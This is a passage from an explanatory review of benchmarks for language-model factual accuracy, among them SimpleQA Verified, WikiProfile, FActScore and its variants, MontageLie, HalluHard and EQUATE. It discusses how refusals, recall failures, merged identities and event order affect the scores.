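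The choice of models for the filter may also have biased the comparison. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new test than on the old one, while most other models' scores changed by less than 2 points. GPT-4o was one of the three filter models, and the two Claude models are successors to another filter model. The evidence is mixed, though, because the successors of Gemini 2.0 Flash show no comparable drop.

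SimpleQA Verified uses questions that were hard for earlier models, so a score of 55 doesn't mean that a model can recall 55% of encyclopedic facts. The score is most useful for comparing models.

### What a refusal costs

BaRDa's prompt requires a one-word answer, yes or no. On an open question, a model can also admit that it doesn't know. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified therefore have three grades, which another language model assigns: correct, incorrect and not attempted. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. A reply that gives both "Malia and Sasha" and "Malia and Jackie" as possibilities, without choosing, counts as not attempted. A reply that settles on Malia and Sasha is correct even if it expresses some doubt.

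Haas and colleagues combine the grades into an F1 score, as OpenAI did. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share right overall, $C/N$, and the share right among those attempted, $C/A$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{C}{N} \cdot \frac{C}{A}}{\frac{C}{N} + \frac{C}{A}} = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

A cautious model that attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 480 right has an F1 of 960/1,600, or 0.60. A model that attempts all 1,000 and gets 560 right has a lower F1, 0.56, but higher accuracy, 56% compared with 48%.

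The two could even be the same model with different instructions. The bolder version would then have guessed at the 400 questions that the cautious one skipped and got 80 (20%) right. The simplified formula shows why this lowers F1. One more attempt with a chance $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, a guess needs a better than 30% chance of being right. A weak model with an F1 of 0.20 gains from any guess with a better than 10% chance, so F1 discourages wild guessing less in weak models than in strong ones.

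Plain accuracy never penalises a guess, whereas a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, penalises any guess that is more likely wrong than right. The table shows all of these measures for the two imaginary models and for two real ones that Haas and colleagues tested, with net scores calculated from their reported figures.

| | Attempted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Right when attempted (%) | F1 | Net score |
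|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 48 | 80 | 60 | +36 |
| Bolder model | 100 | 56 | 56 | 56 | +12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −28.2 |

GPT-4o scored 15 points higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy but 31 points lower on the net score. Among the 13 models in the comparison, Opus 4 ranked ninth on accuracy, seventh on F1 and second on the share of attempted questions answered correctly. That last measure has the same weakness as BaRDa's consistency score, because each model's own responses determine which questions count.

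For users who can't check the answers, a wrong date is worse than no date, so the net score is closer to what matters. But it is a bad guide to how many facts a model has in memory, because it underestimates models that refuse too readily.

Epoch AI had this second problem. It reports plain accuracy because it finds that easier to interpret, and until August 2026 it gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Haiku 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 18%, even if every answer it gave had been correct.

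On August 27, Epoch began asking models for their single best guess on each question, using an added instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." It chose the wording after testing nine versions, as well as the question alone, on 12 models. The average refusal rate among retested models fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired the old scores.

The scores under Epoch's new prompt compare models' memory more fairly, but they no longer measure or reward a model's ability to tell when it doesn't know an answer, which is useful. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer thinking, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning may help a model notice when it doesn't know the answer.

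### Recent scores

When SimpleQA Verified came out in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 of 55.6. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the test had risen from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, in its announcement of a wider set of factuality tests called FACTS. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an April 2026 report by Anthropic, gives 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, a figure taken from Anthropic's chart. With 1,000 questions, scores near 70% have a margin of sampling error of about 2.8 points either way, and each company ran its own tests, so these results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Mythos Preview knew more.

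By September 2026, the trade-off between answering and declining was visible in two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. Counting only right answers would therefore have suggested progress in factual knowledge that the net score did not show.

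The evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses a different set of questions for its AA-Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the index was new, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44. Models have therefore improved a great deal on this kind of fact, even when wrong answers are penalised.

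The SimpleQA Verified questions are public, so a high score may reflect training on them rather than broad knowledge. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included the questions.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models have usually learned the facts they get wrong. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

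Each fact links two things in the order in which the Wikipedia article mentions them. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question gives Oasis and requires the club. A reverse question gives the club and requires Oasis. The ten questions measure different things:

- Two test *encoding*, which means whether the model has the fact stored at all. The model gets the article's text up to the point just before the answer, about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it.
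- Four test *recall*, with no passage to help. Two are direct questions and two are reverse questions, in different wordings.
- Four test *recognition*. These are the same direct and reverse questions with four options to choose from.

The researchers collected eight replies to each question, and a language model graded them. The grade $g(q)$ for a question is the share of right answers among the replies that were clearly right or wrong. A fact $f$ counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the encoding questions $\mathcal{E}_f$, and as known if it passes all four of the recall questions $Q_f$:

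$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Models had to pass the encoding questions without "thinking" (producing intermediate steps before the answer). Calderon and colleagues ran the recall questions both with and without thinking. They tested 13 models and graded over 4 million replies.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking (26–34% in the paper's results section) and 11–12% with thinking.

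Part of this gap comes from the definitions of encoding and recall. Suppose a model passed each question on 92% of the facts, with failures scattered at random. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions on about 99% of facts but all four recall questions on only about 72%, even though all the questions were equally hard. The real effect is smaller, because a model that misses a fact in one wording will often miss it in another. The definitions can't explain the whole gap. Even on direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

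The encoding questions may also not show that a fact is stored, because a hundred words of context narrow down the possible answers and a model might guess. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and they did not let the models think before answering, which makes inference harder, but some answers are probably still informed guesses. The 95–98% is best read as the share of facts that a model can produce with a strong hint.

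Larger models mostly encoded more of the facts. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that a model had encoded but could not recall rose, reaching as high as 40% without thinking, because the larger models had encoded more facts in the first place.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but it recalled them much less often. It had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

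Surprisingly, thinking helps models answer questions whose answers cannot be deduced, such as where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking merely made the replies more varied, so that some would be right by luck, but they found that the models designed for thinking became more consistent. Thinking also let these models correctly answer questions about 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Intermediate steps most likely help a model find facts it has already encoded, much as people remember a name by thinking of related things.

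Given these results, a wrong answer on SimpleQA Verified may not mean that the model lacks the fact. A model that gives the wrong birthday for Racim may not have stored the date, or may have stored it but failed to recall it for this question. WikiProfile's facts come only from Wikipedia and are fairly prominent, so failed recall may be a less common explanation for errors on SimpleQA Verified's more obscure questions.

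### Recognition is easier than recall

Nearly all the models had more trouble recalling answers to reverse questions than to direct ones. GPT-5's recall rate was 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Earlier researchers called this pattern the reversal curse and often took it to mean that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. But when Calderon and colleagues gave the models four options to choose from, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

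Guessing can't account for this, because the correct option changed position from one reply to the next, and a model that chose at random would pass a given question less than 3% of the time. The researchers conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them.

Alternatively, the model may answer a reverse question using only the direct link. If the options include Oasis, the model can start from Oasis, recall where the band first played and check whether that matches the club in the question. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that a model can often pick out an answer it cannot produce, but it doesn't show how models store the fact.

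This matters for BaRDa because its yes/no items state the whole fact. "Is it true that metal conducts electricity?" names both the metal and the electricity, so the model only has to accept or reject the link. BaRDa's factual accuracy therefore measures recognition, and does so more weakly than WikiProfile, since a random guess is right half the time instead of a quarter of the time. WikiProfile has no yes/no items, so the size of the gap might differ for them. But correctly accepting "Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1896" is little evidence that a model could supply the date.

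A yes/no test of encyclopedic facts would also depend on the falsehoods its makers chose. Rejecting the claim that the artist Racim was born in 1650 requires only a rough idea of his period, but rejecting June 25, 1896 requires knowledge of the exact day. BaRDa has the same problem in principle, but it is worse for dates and numbers because there are many wrong answers at every distance from the right one.

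A low recall score can also mislead. Checking a list of names and dates requires recognition more than recall, so a model with a poor score on SimpleQA Verified might do it well.

### Articles that a model writes from memory

SimpleQA Verified and WikiProfile depend on facts that somebody else selected. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) let the models select the facts. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush from memory, then articles on the people and things it had linked to, and so on until it had written about a million articles. They did the same on a smaller scale with two other models.

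To check the articles, the researchers sampled some and had another language model extract up to ten atomic facts, or single-point claims, from each. The model then compared each claim with the Wikipedia article on the subject and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable.

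These percentages cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, which made up 56.7% of the sample. For subjects without one, the researchers searched 133 selected websites, such as government sites and academic publishers. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims.

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which describes the public website that hosts the articles, reports how the results change with distance from the starting point, Vannevar Bush. One link away, 94.0% of claims had support and 4.0% were unverifiable. Six links away, 56.0% had support and 43.0% were unverifiable. The refuted share never rose above 2%. The researchers take this to mean that less evidence is available on obscure subjects, and that the model isn't making more false claims about them.

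That is only partly convincing. True claims about obscure subjects are harder to confirm because less is written about them. But WikiProfile found that recall is worst for rare facts, so one would also expect a model to invent details about these subjects. The share of true claims in the random sample could be from about 68% to 99%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are true. The small refuted share is also uncertain. One person rechecked 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts and agreed with most of them, which supports the broad split but not a figure as precise as 1.2%.

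Saeed and Razniewski stress that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, the multi-subject exam. The two numbers are hard to compare, because every MMLU question has four options and a known answer, whereas every claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as a failure in the 68.4% figure.

GPT-5-mini's score on SimpleQA Verified makes a better comparison, since both tests require recall of encyclopedic facts. It attempted 40.4% of the questions there and got 42.8% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 17.3%. By the checker's verdicts, at least 68% of the claims in its own articles were right, counting every unverifiable claim as false. SimpleQA Verified uses questions that other models found hard, while a model writing an article can stick to what it remembers. An omission from an article is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the fact, and a wrong answer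 to a hard question is weak evidence of how often the model's own claims are true.

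## Assertions of several sentences: SLAQ, FActScore and MontageLie

BaRDa scores one sentence at a time, but people mostly read answers of a paragraph or more. A good score on single statements can mislead them about longer texts for two reasons. A model may get a fact right when asked only for that fact, but get it wrong in a long answer. A passage may also be false as a whole even if every sentence in it is true, for example because it combines the lives of two people who share a name.

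### The same facts asked separately and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested the first possibility with a benchmark called SLAQ. The researchers collected 600 Wikipedia articles, half popular and half obscure, on subjects from algebra to theology. An OpenAI model wrote five questions about each article and one longer query that combined them, and the researchers checked its output by hand. For example, the five questions on the Punic Wars cover the dates of the first war, the total length of the wars, the two powers that fought, the famous Carthaginian general, and what he took with him to Italy. Each model answered the five questions separately and also the combined query.

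The 16 models were open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. None were frontier models, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems that most people use.

Most of the models got 30–50% of the 3,000 facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest did better on the separate questions. For almost every model, 73–78% of the facts were consistent, meaning that both answers were right or both were wrong, but every model got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. In most of the inconsistent cases, the model answered the separate question correctly and got the same fact wrong in the long answer. Unless it had guessed, it had the fact stored and failed to produce it, as often happened in WikiProfile.

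In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about 5 points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. Some of the drop may instead come from answers that stop short, since a fact that the model leaves out counts as wrong. The later facts may also be harder, since a model that writes five questions about an article may well begin with the most basic ones. Accuracy on the separate questions, broken down by position, would help show how much of the 21-point drop comes from position itself, but the published breakdown covers only the long answers.

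Right and wrong answers also came in streaks. When a model got the first four facts right, it got the fifth right 57% of the time, compared with 30.1% overall. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy on the next fact was 24%. The researchers call this momentum and think errors lead to further errors.

However, streaks like these can appear even if no answer affects the next. Suppose a model gets 80% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Four right answers in a row almost always mean that the topic is easy, so the chance of a fifth is about 80%. SLAQ mixes popular and obscure topics, and its figures combine strong and weak models, so some of the streaks must come from such differences.

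The researchers also switched off components in four small Qwen models, one at a time, to find which ones each answer depended on, then compared the sets for the short and long answers. The share of components in common was 0.316 for facts the model got right in both answers and 0.272 for facts it got right in only one. This fits the idea that a model sometimes retrieves a fact by a different route in a long answer, but the difference is small and doesn't show that the change of route causes the error.

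### From the accuracy of a claim to the accuracy of an answer

A reader who relies on a whole answer needs all of its claims to be true. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A model whose score on single facts looks excellent would then make at least one mistake in four out of ten such answers.

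The streaks in SLAQ show that the answers are not independent. If they were, the chance of five right answers would be 30.1% of the chance of four. It is actually 57%, so assuming independence would give an estimate that is too low by almost half.

When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than the simple formula predicts. Suppose a model has 99% accuracy on nine topics out of ten and 59% on the tenth. Its average is still 95%, but about 81% of its ten-claim answers would have no errors, because most of the errors fall in answers on the difficult topic. The same average could leave anywhere from 50% of answers free of errors, if no answer had more than one, to 95%, if every answer with an error were wrong throughout. All of these figures assume that a claim is as likely to be true in a long answer as on its own, which didn't hold for most of the models in SLAQ.

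### Scoring a text claim by claim

Researchers usually score a long text by splitting it into atomic facts and checking each one, as Saeed and Razniewski did with the LLMpedia articles. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method. Three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and human raters checked the atomic facts against Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 atomic facts. Splitting sentences matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences combined supported and unsupported information.

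Suppose a response contains $n$ atomic facts. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the chosen source, here Wikipedia, supports fact number $i$, and 0 if it does not. The score of the response is the share of its facts that have support:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of this score over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

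Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. The second assumption is still strong, since it gives a mistake about someone's profession the same weight as a mistake about a minor award.

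The score also doesn't penalize omissions. One biography of Mary I of England has high precision but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests, and its score ranged from 80% for the people who appear most often in training data to 16% for the rarest. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts along with the score.

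In all three systems, facts that came later in a biography were less likely to be supported, which resembles the drop in SLAQ. The cause is again uncertain. Early errors may lead to later ones, but biographies also tend to begin with nationality and profession, which many texts mention, and then move on to details that few texts mention.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version in which language models split the text and check each fact against retrieved passages. For each of the three systems, the best variant's average score came within 2 points of the human one, but a method can get the average right while misjudging individual facts. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a method based on a smaller Llama model, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported facts, so its overall scores could be too high. The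 Llama method made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out.

### True claims about two different people

Because the formula checks each fact separately, it relies on an assumption beyond the three. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, point out that such methods treat a text as factual whenever all of its claims are. They use a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-2-13b-chat to show that this assumption can fail.

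Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure from American football who died in 1970. The biography merges them into one swimmer, with the first man's birth and the second man's death. One page or the other supports each claim, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%. The table reduces the biography to three claims.

| Claim about Dick Hanley | Page that supports it | Counts in FActScore | Counts in D-FActScore |
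|---|---|---|---|
| He was a swimmer | The swimmer | Yes | Yes |
| He was born in 1936 | The swimmer | Yes | Yes |
| He died in 1970 | The football figure | Yes | No |

Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts belong to the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person. The method then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the group only against that person's page. Let $d_i$ be 1 if that one page supports fact number $i$, and 0 if it does not, even if another page does. The corrected score of a response is then

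$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

All three claims in the table seem to be about one man, so they form one group. The swimmer is the best match, and his page doesn't support a death in 1970. The three-claim version therefore scores 67% instead of 100%. In a full example from the paper, a biography of John Hemming that mixes three people scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

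To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human raters then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 |
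| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 |

The correction changes which of the two smaller models looks better. Llama copied more from the passages, which gave it a high FActScore, but it was worse at distinguishing people who shared a name. The researchers chose ambiguous names, so the differences would be smaller for ordinary ones.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the three models in the same order but misses much of the problem. For Llama, it gives a difference of 8.9 points, about half the difference the human raters found.

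D-FActScore also covers only one way that true claims can combine into a false text. Chiang and Lee give an example it doesn't cover, in which a text says that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both claims are true, but the mountain's height doesn't explain the city's population.

### True events in a misleading order

A writer can suggest a false cause by changing the order of events, without using the word "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the story puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

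Zheng and colleagues built the MontageLie benchmark from such stories. It has 1,303 source texts, all TV transcripts or works of literature, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split every summary into events and then retold the events in four wrong orders. To keep the model from restoring the right order, the researchers gave it one event at a time and told it that each happened after the text so far.

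MontageLie measures how far each order of events departs from the true one by the share of event pairs that are reversed. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of them, which falls in the hardest of the four levels (5–15%). At the easiest level, 80–90% of the pairs are reversed and the story runs almost backwards.

The benchmark tests automatic evaluators, programs that score how well a summary matches its source. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50. FActScore got 50.45, and the best existing evaluator in the comparison, GPT-4o-mini judging each summary as a whole, got 64.23. FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini for its checking.

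Both results are poor, but for different reasons. A FActScore checker that never made a mistake would find support for every event in both the accurate summary and the misleading one, so it would give both 100% and every comparison would be a tie. A stronger model would therefore not help unless the atomic facts mentioned the order of events. An evaluator that reads the whole summary has the information it needs, and larger models used it better. Qwen 3 models improved from 50.9 at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 at 32 billion. All the models in this comparison are small or old by late 2026, so 64.23 is probably well below what the best current models could do.

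Zheng and colleagues also propose a fix, DoveScore, which separates facts about events from descriptions and checks the order of the events:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha) \cdot S_D$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events. $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports. $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of supported event pairs that are in the wrong order. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but 35% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. It gets $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.72$, whereas FActScore would give it a perfect 1.

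If every step worked perfectly, all the accurate summaries would score 1, all the misleading ones would score less, and the AUC would be 100. DoveScore's actual AUC was 65.25, only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini's when it read the whole summary. On the hardest level, DoveScore got 57.87, below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's 59.24. DoveScore's formula accounts for order, but a language model still has to split the text, check the facts and work out the sequence, and mistakes in these steps undo most of the benefit.

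### Keeping the context when splitting a text

Splitting can lose information even within one sentence. For example, the claim that France had 64.5 million inhabitants in 2026, not counting its overseas departments, might yield the atomic fact "France has 64.5 million inhabitants". This leaves out the year and the exclusion, so a checker might compare it with the wrong statistic. But if the method keeps the sentence whole, a mistake about the year makes the entire claim count as false.

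In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid both problems by storing a main claim with its qualifiers. The French example becomes a main claim about the population, with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. The checker receives all three together but scores each separately, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence gets two thirds of the credit.

They tested TriQua on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that human raters had scored for FActScore. With each of five language models, TriQua's scores were closer to the human scores than those of two rival methods. The improvement was slight. TriQua's average error was about 8 points per biography, at most a point lower than the better rival's. The human scores measure the share of atomic facts that are supported, so agreement with them can't show that a method detects when a biography merges two people or puts facts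 in a misleading order.

Sometimes the best way to keep a claim's context is not to split it. On a collection of short claims supplied with the evidence needed to check them, one large Qwen model achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 with TriQua. A smaller Qwen model scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua. Liu and colleagues note that this setting favours checking claims whole, because splitting might help more when the checker has to search for the evidence itself.

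*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. Its program lists the people, things, dates and other elements in a sentence and links the pairs that the sentence connects. If the links form long chains or separate groups, the program checks the linked pairs one at a time, using the whole sentence as context, and searches again for any it can't settle. Otherwise it checks the sentence as a whole. With GPT-4o-mini, this rule reduced the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21% with no loss of accuracy.

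The main test used 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers, along with two scientific datasets. Wang and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of sentences it managed to judge by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences. ElementCheck scored highest with each of five language models, with results from 52.4% to 65.9%.

Much of that lead comes from covering more sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and two rivals could all judge, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 74.4% for the rival VeriScore, and the difference was not statistically significant. ElementCheck scored higher than VeriScore, 57.1% to 51.8%, when they also had to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the evidence fails to confirm.

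Both methods preserve context within a sentence better than a plain list of atomic facts. But most of the context that matters in the Hanley biography and in MontageLie is between sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ElementCheck only partly addresses this kind of error, and neither method's tests include stories with reordered events. A checker that checks each sentence separately could still mark every sentence of a misleading story as correct.

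### Long answers from newer models

Newer models make few errors on some tests of long answers. LongFact, a 2024 benchmark, tests detailed responses on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Its checking program, SAFE, splits each response into atomic facts and checks each one against Google search results. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that the GPT-5 models can reduce the share of unsupported claims on LongFact to about 1%, even without web access.

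On their own benchmark, HalluHard, released in February 2026, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 71.8%, or 64.8% with thinking. Web search lowered the rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

A model that gets nearly everything right on LongFact can do this badly on HalluHard because the two tests differ in several ways:

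- LongFact's topics are mostly well documented online. HalluHard's 950 opening questions concern law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and many depend on details that few sources contain.
- HalluHard continues each conversation for three turns, with another language model writing the follow-up questions.
- In the three subjects other than programming, the model has to cite a source for its claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.
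- In programming, one invented package or function makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

The citation rule probably accounts for a large part of the gap. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 without web search cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 38.6% of its claims, but the cited source didn't support 83.9% of them. Web search reduced these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%. One typical error is to cite the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA required answers that don't change over time. A rate of 60% therefore means that a reader who followed the citations would often not find what the model had attributed to them, not that 60% of the claims are false.

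SAFE is more lenient, since it accepts support from anywhere on the web, but it is also less thorough. It uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns, while HalluHard's checker can open the full text. Two people judged whether the source supported each of about 120 claims. HalluHard's checker agreed with them 87.9% of the time, and SAFE 81.8%. With so few claims, this is only modest evidence that the newer checker is better. The disagreements do show that some of the errors measured on either benchmark are the checker's mistakes.

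The three-turn conversations also give some evidence that errors carry over. In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose with each turn, and 3–20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Unlike the streaks in SLAQ, a repeated false reference is hard to explain by the difficulty of the topic alone, because the model's earlier answer is still in the context and the model seems to be copying from it. In programming, the rates fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues think this is because the follow-up questions moved from building a whole program to fixing a single function, which gave the model less opportunity to hallucinate.

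## Arithmetic: EQUATE and later tests of calculation

Suppose a magnet can lift at most 50 grams and a paperclip weighs 1.2 grams. Then the magnet can lift 41 paperclips (49.2 grams) but not 42 (50.4 grams). The two hypotheses differ in a single digit, but the first has the gold label "yes" and the second "no". BaRDa leaves out inferences of this kind, so a model could get a high score on it without being able to do arithmetic.

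The paperclip problem takes several skills. A model has to read the numerals and units well enough to treat 1.2 grams and 1,200 milligrams as the same weight. It has to choose an operation, either multiplying 1.2 by the number of paperclips or dividing 50 by 1.2. Then it has to calculate exactly and compare the result with the limit. These skills can fail separately. A model that divides correctly gets about 41.67, but if it rounds to the nearest whole number, as people usually do, it wrongly answers 42.

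### EQUATE

In 2019, systems that did well on ordinary inference data did badly on quantities. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) contains five sets of premises and hypotheses that require at least some reasoning about numbers.

Three of the sets use real text from the early entailment contests, CNN articles and their summaries, and headlines on an economics forum on Reddit. In one pair, David Dewhurst has 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he fails to get 50%. If the precincts are about equal in size, winning every remaining vote would take him to about 48.2%, so the hypothesis follows.

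The other two sets are artificial, and each tests one skill. The "stress test" requires comparing numbers, for example to judge whether an agency that employs 100 men employs fewer than 700. AwpNLI consists of school word problems rewritten as inferences. For example, Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, so he has 18 dollars left. Each inference also has a false version, in which a nearby wrong number replaces the right one.

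Ravichander and colleagues tested nine published systems, all trained on MultiNLI, against two baselines. One always gives the most common label in the set. The other is given the hypothesis without the premise. The table shows accuracy for both baselines, the two strongest systems on MultiNLI, and Q-REAS, a program the researchers wrote. "GPT" here is OpenAI's first model of that name, from 2018.

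| Test set | Pairs | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | BERT (%) | GPT (%) | Q-REAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment contests | 166 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 68.1 | 56.6 |
| CNN news | 968 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 61.1 |
| Reddit headlines | 250 | 58.4 | 40.8 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Stress test | 7,500 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 71.5 |

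BERT scored 83.8% on MultiNLI, but it barely beat the most-common-label baseline on one of the two artificial sets and fell below it on the other. Five of the nine systems got exactly 50.7% on AwpNLI, as one would expect if they gave nearly every pair the same answer. No system beat the baseline on the Reddit headlines. The gap may partly reflect that MultiNLI is easier than it looks, since the hypothesis-only baseline scored 53% there with three labels to choose from.

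BERT and GPT did much better on the news pairs, though perhaps not by reasoning about the numbers. To test this, the researchers changed a number in the hypothesis of news pairs labeled "entailment", for example from 79 deaths to 80. GPT's accuracy was 51% on the 218 altered pairs, compared with 72% on the unaltered ones.

This drop somewhat exaggerates the problem. About 43% of GPT's errors on the altered pairs were answers of "neutral" where the gold label was "contradiction". In these cases GPT failed to treat the two numbers as contradictory, but it did not label the hypothesis as entailed. It did so in only about 28% of the altered pairs.

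Q-REAS has the opposite strengths. It extracts each quantity with its unit, discards quantities that it can't sensibly compare, and looks for an equation that produces the hypothesis's number from the numbers in the premise. It got 98% of the altered pairs right. But it handles the words around the numbers poorly, and can match "two people were injured in the attack" with "two people perpetrated the attack". GPT was better on all three sets of real text, and Q-REAS was far better on both artificial sets. For these systems, a high score on one kind of inference did not imply a high score on the other.

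### Number format, approximation and calculation

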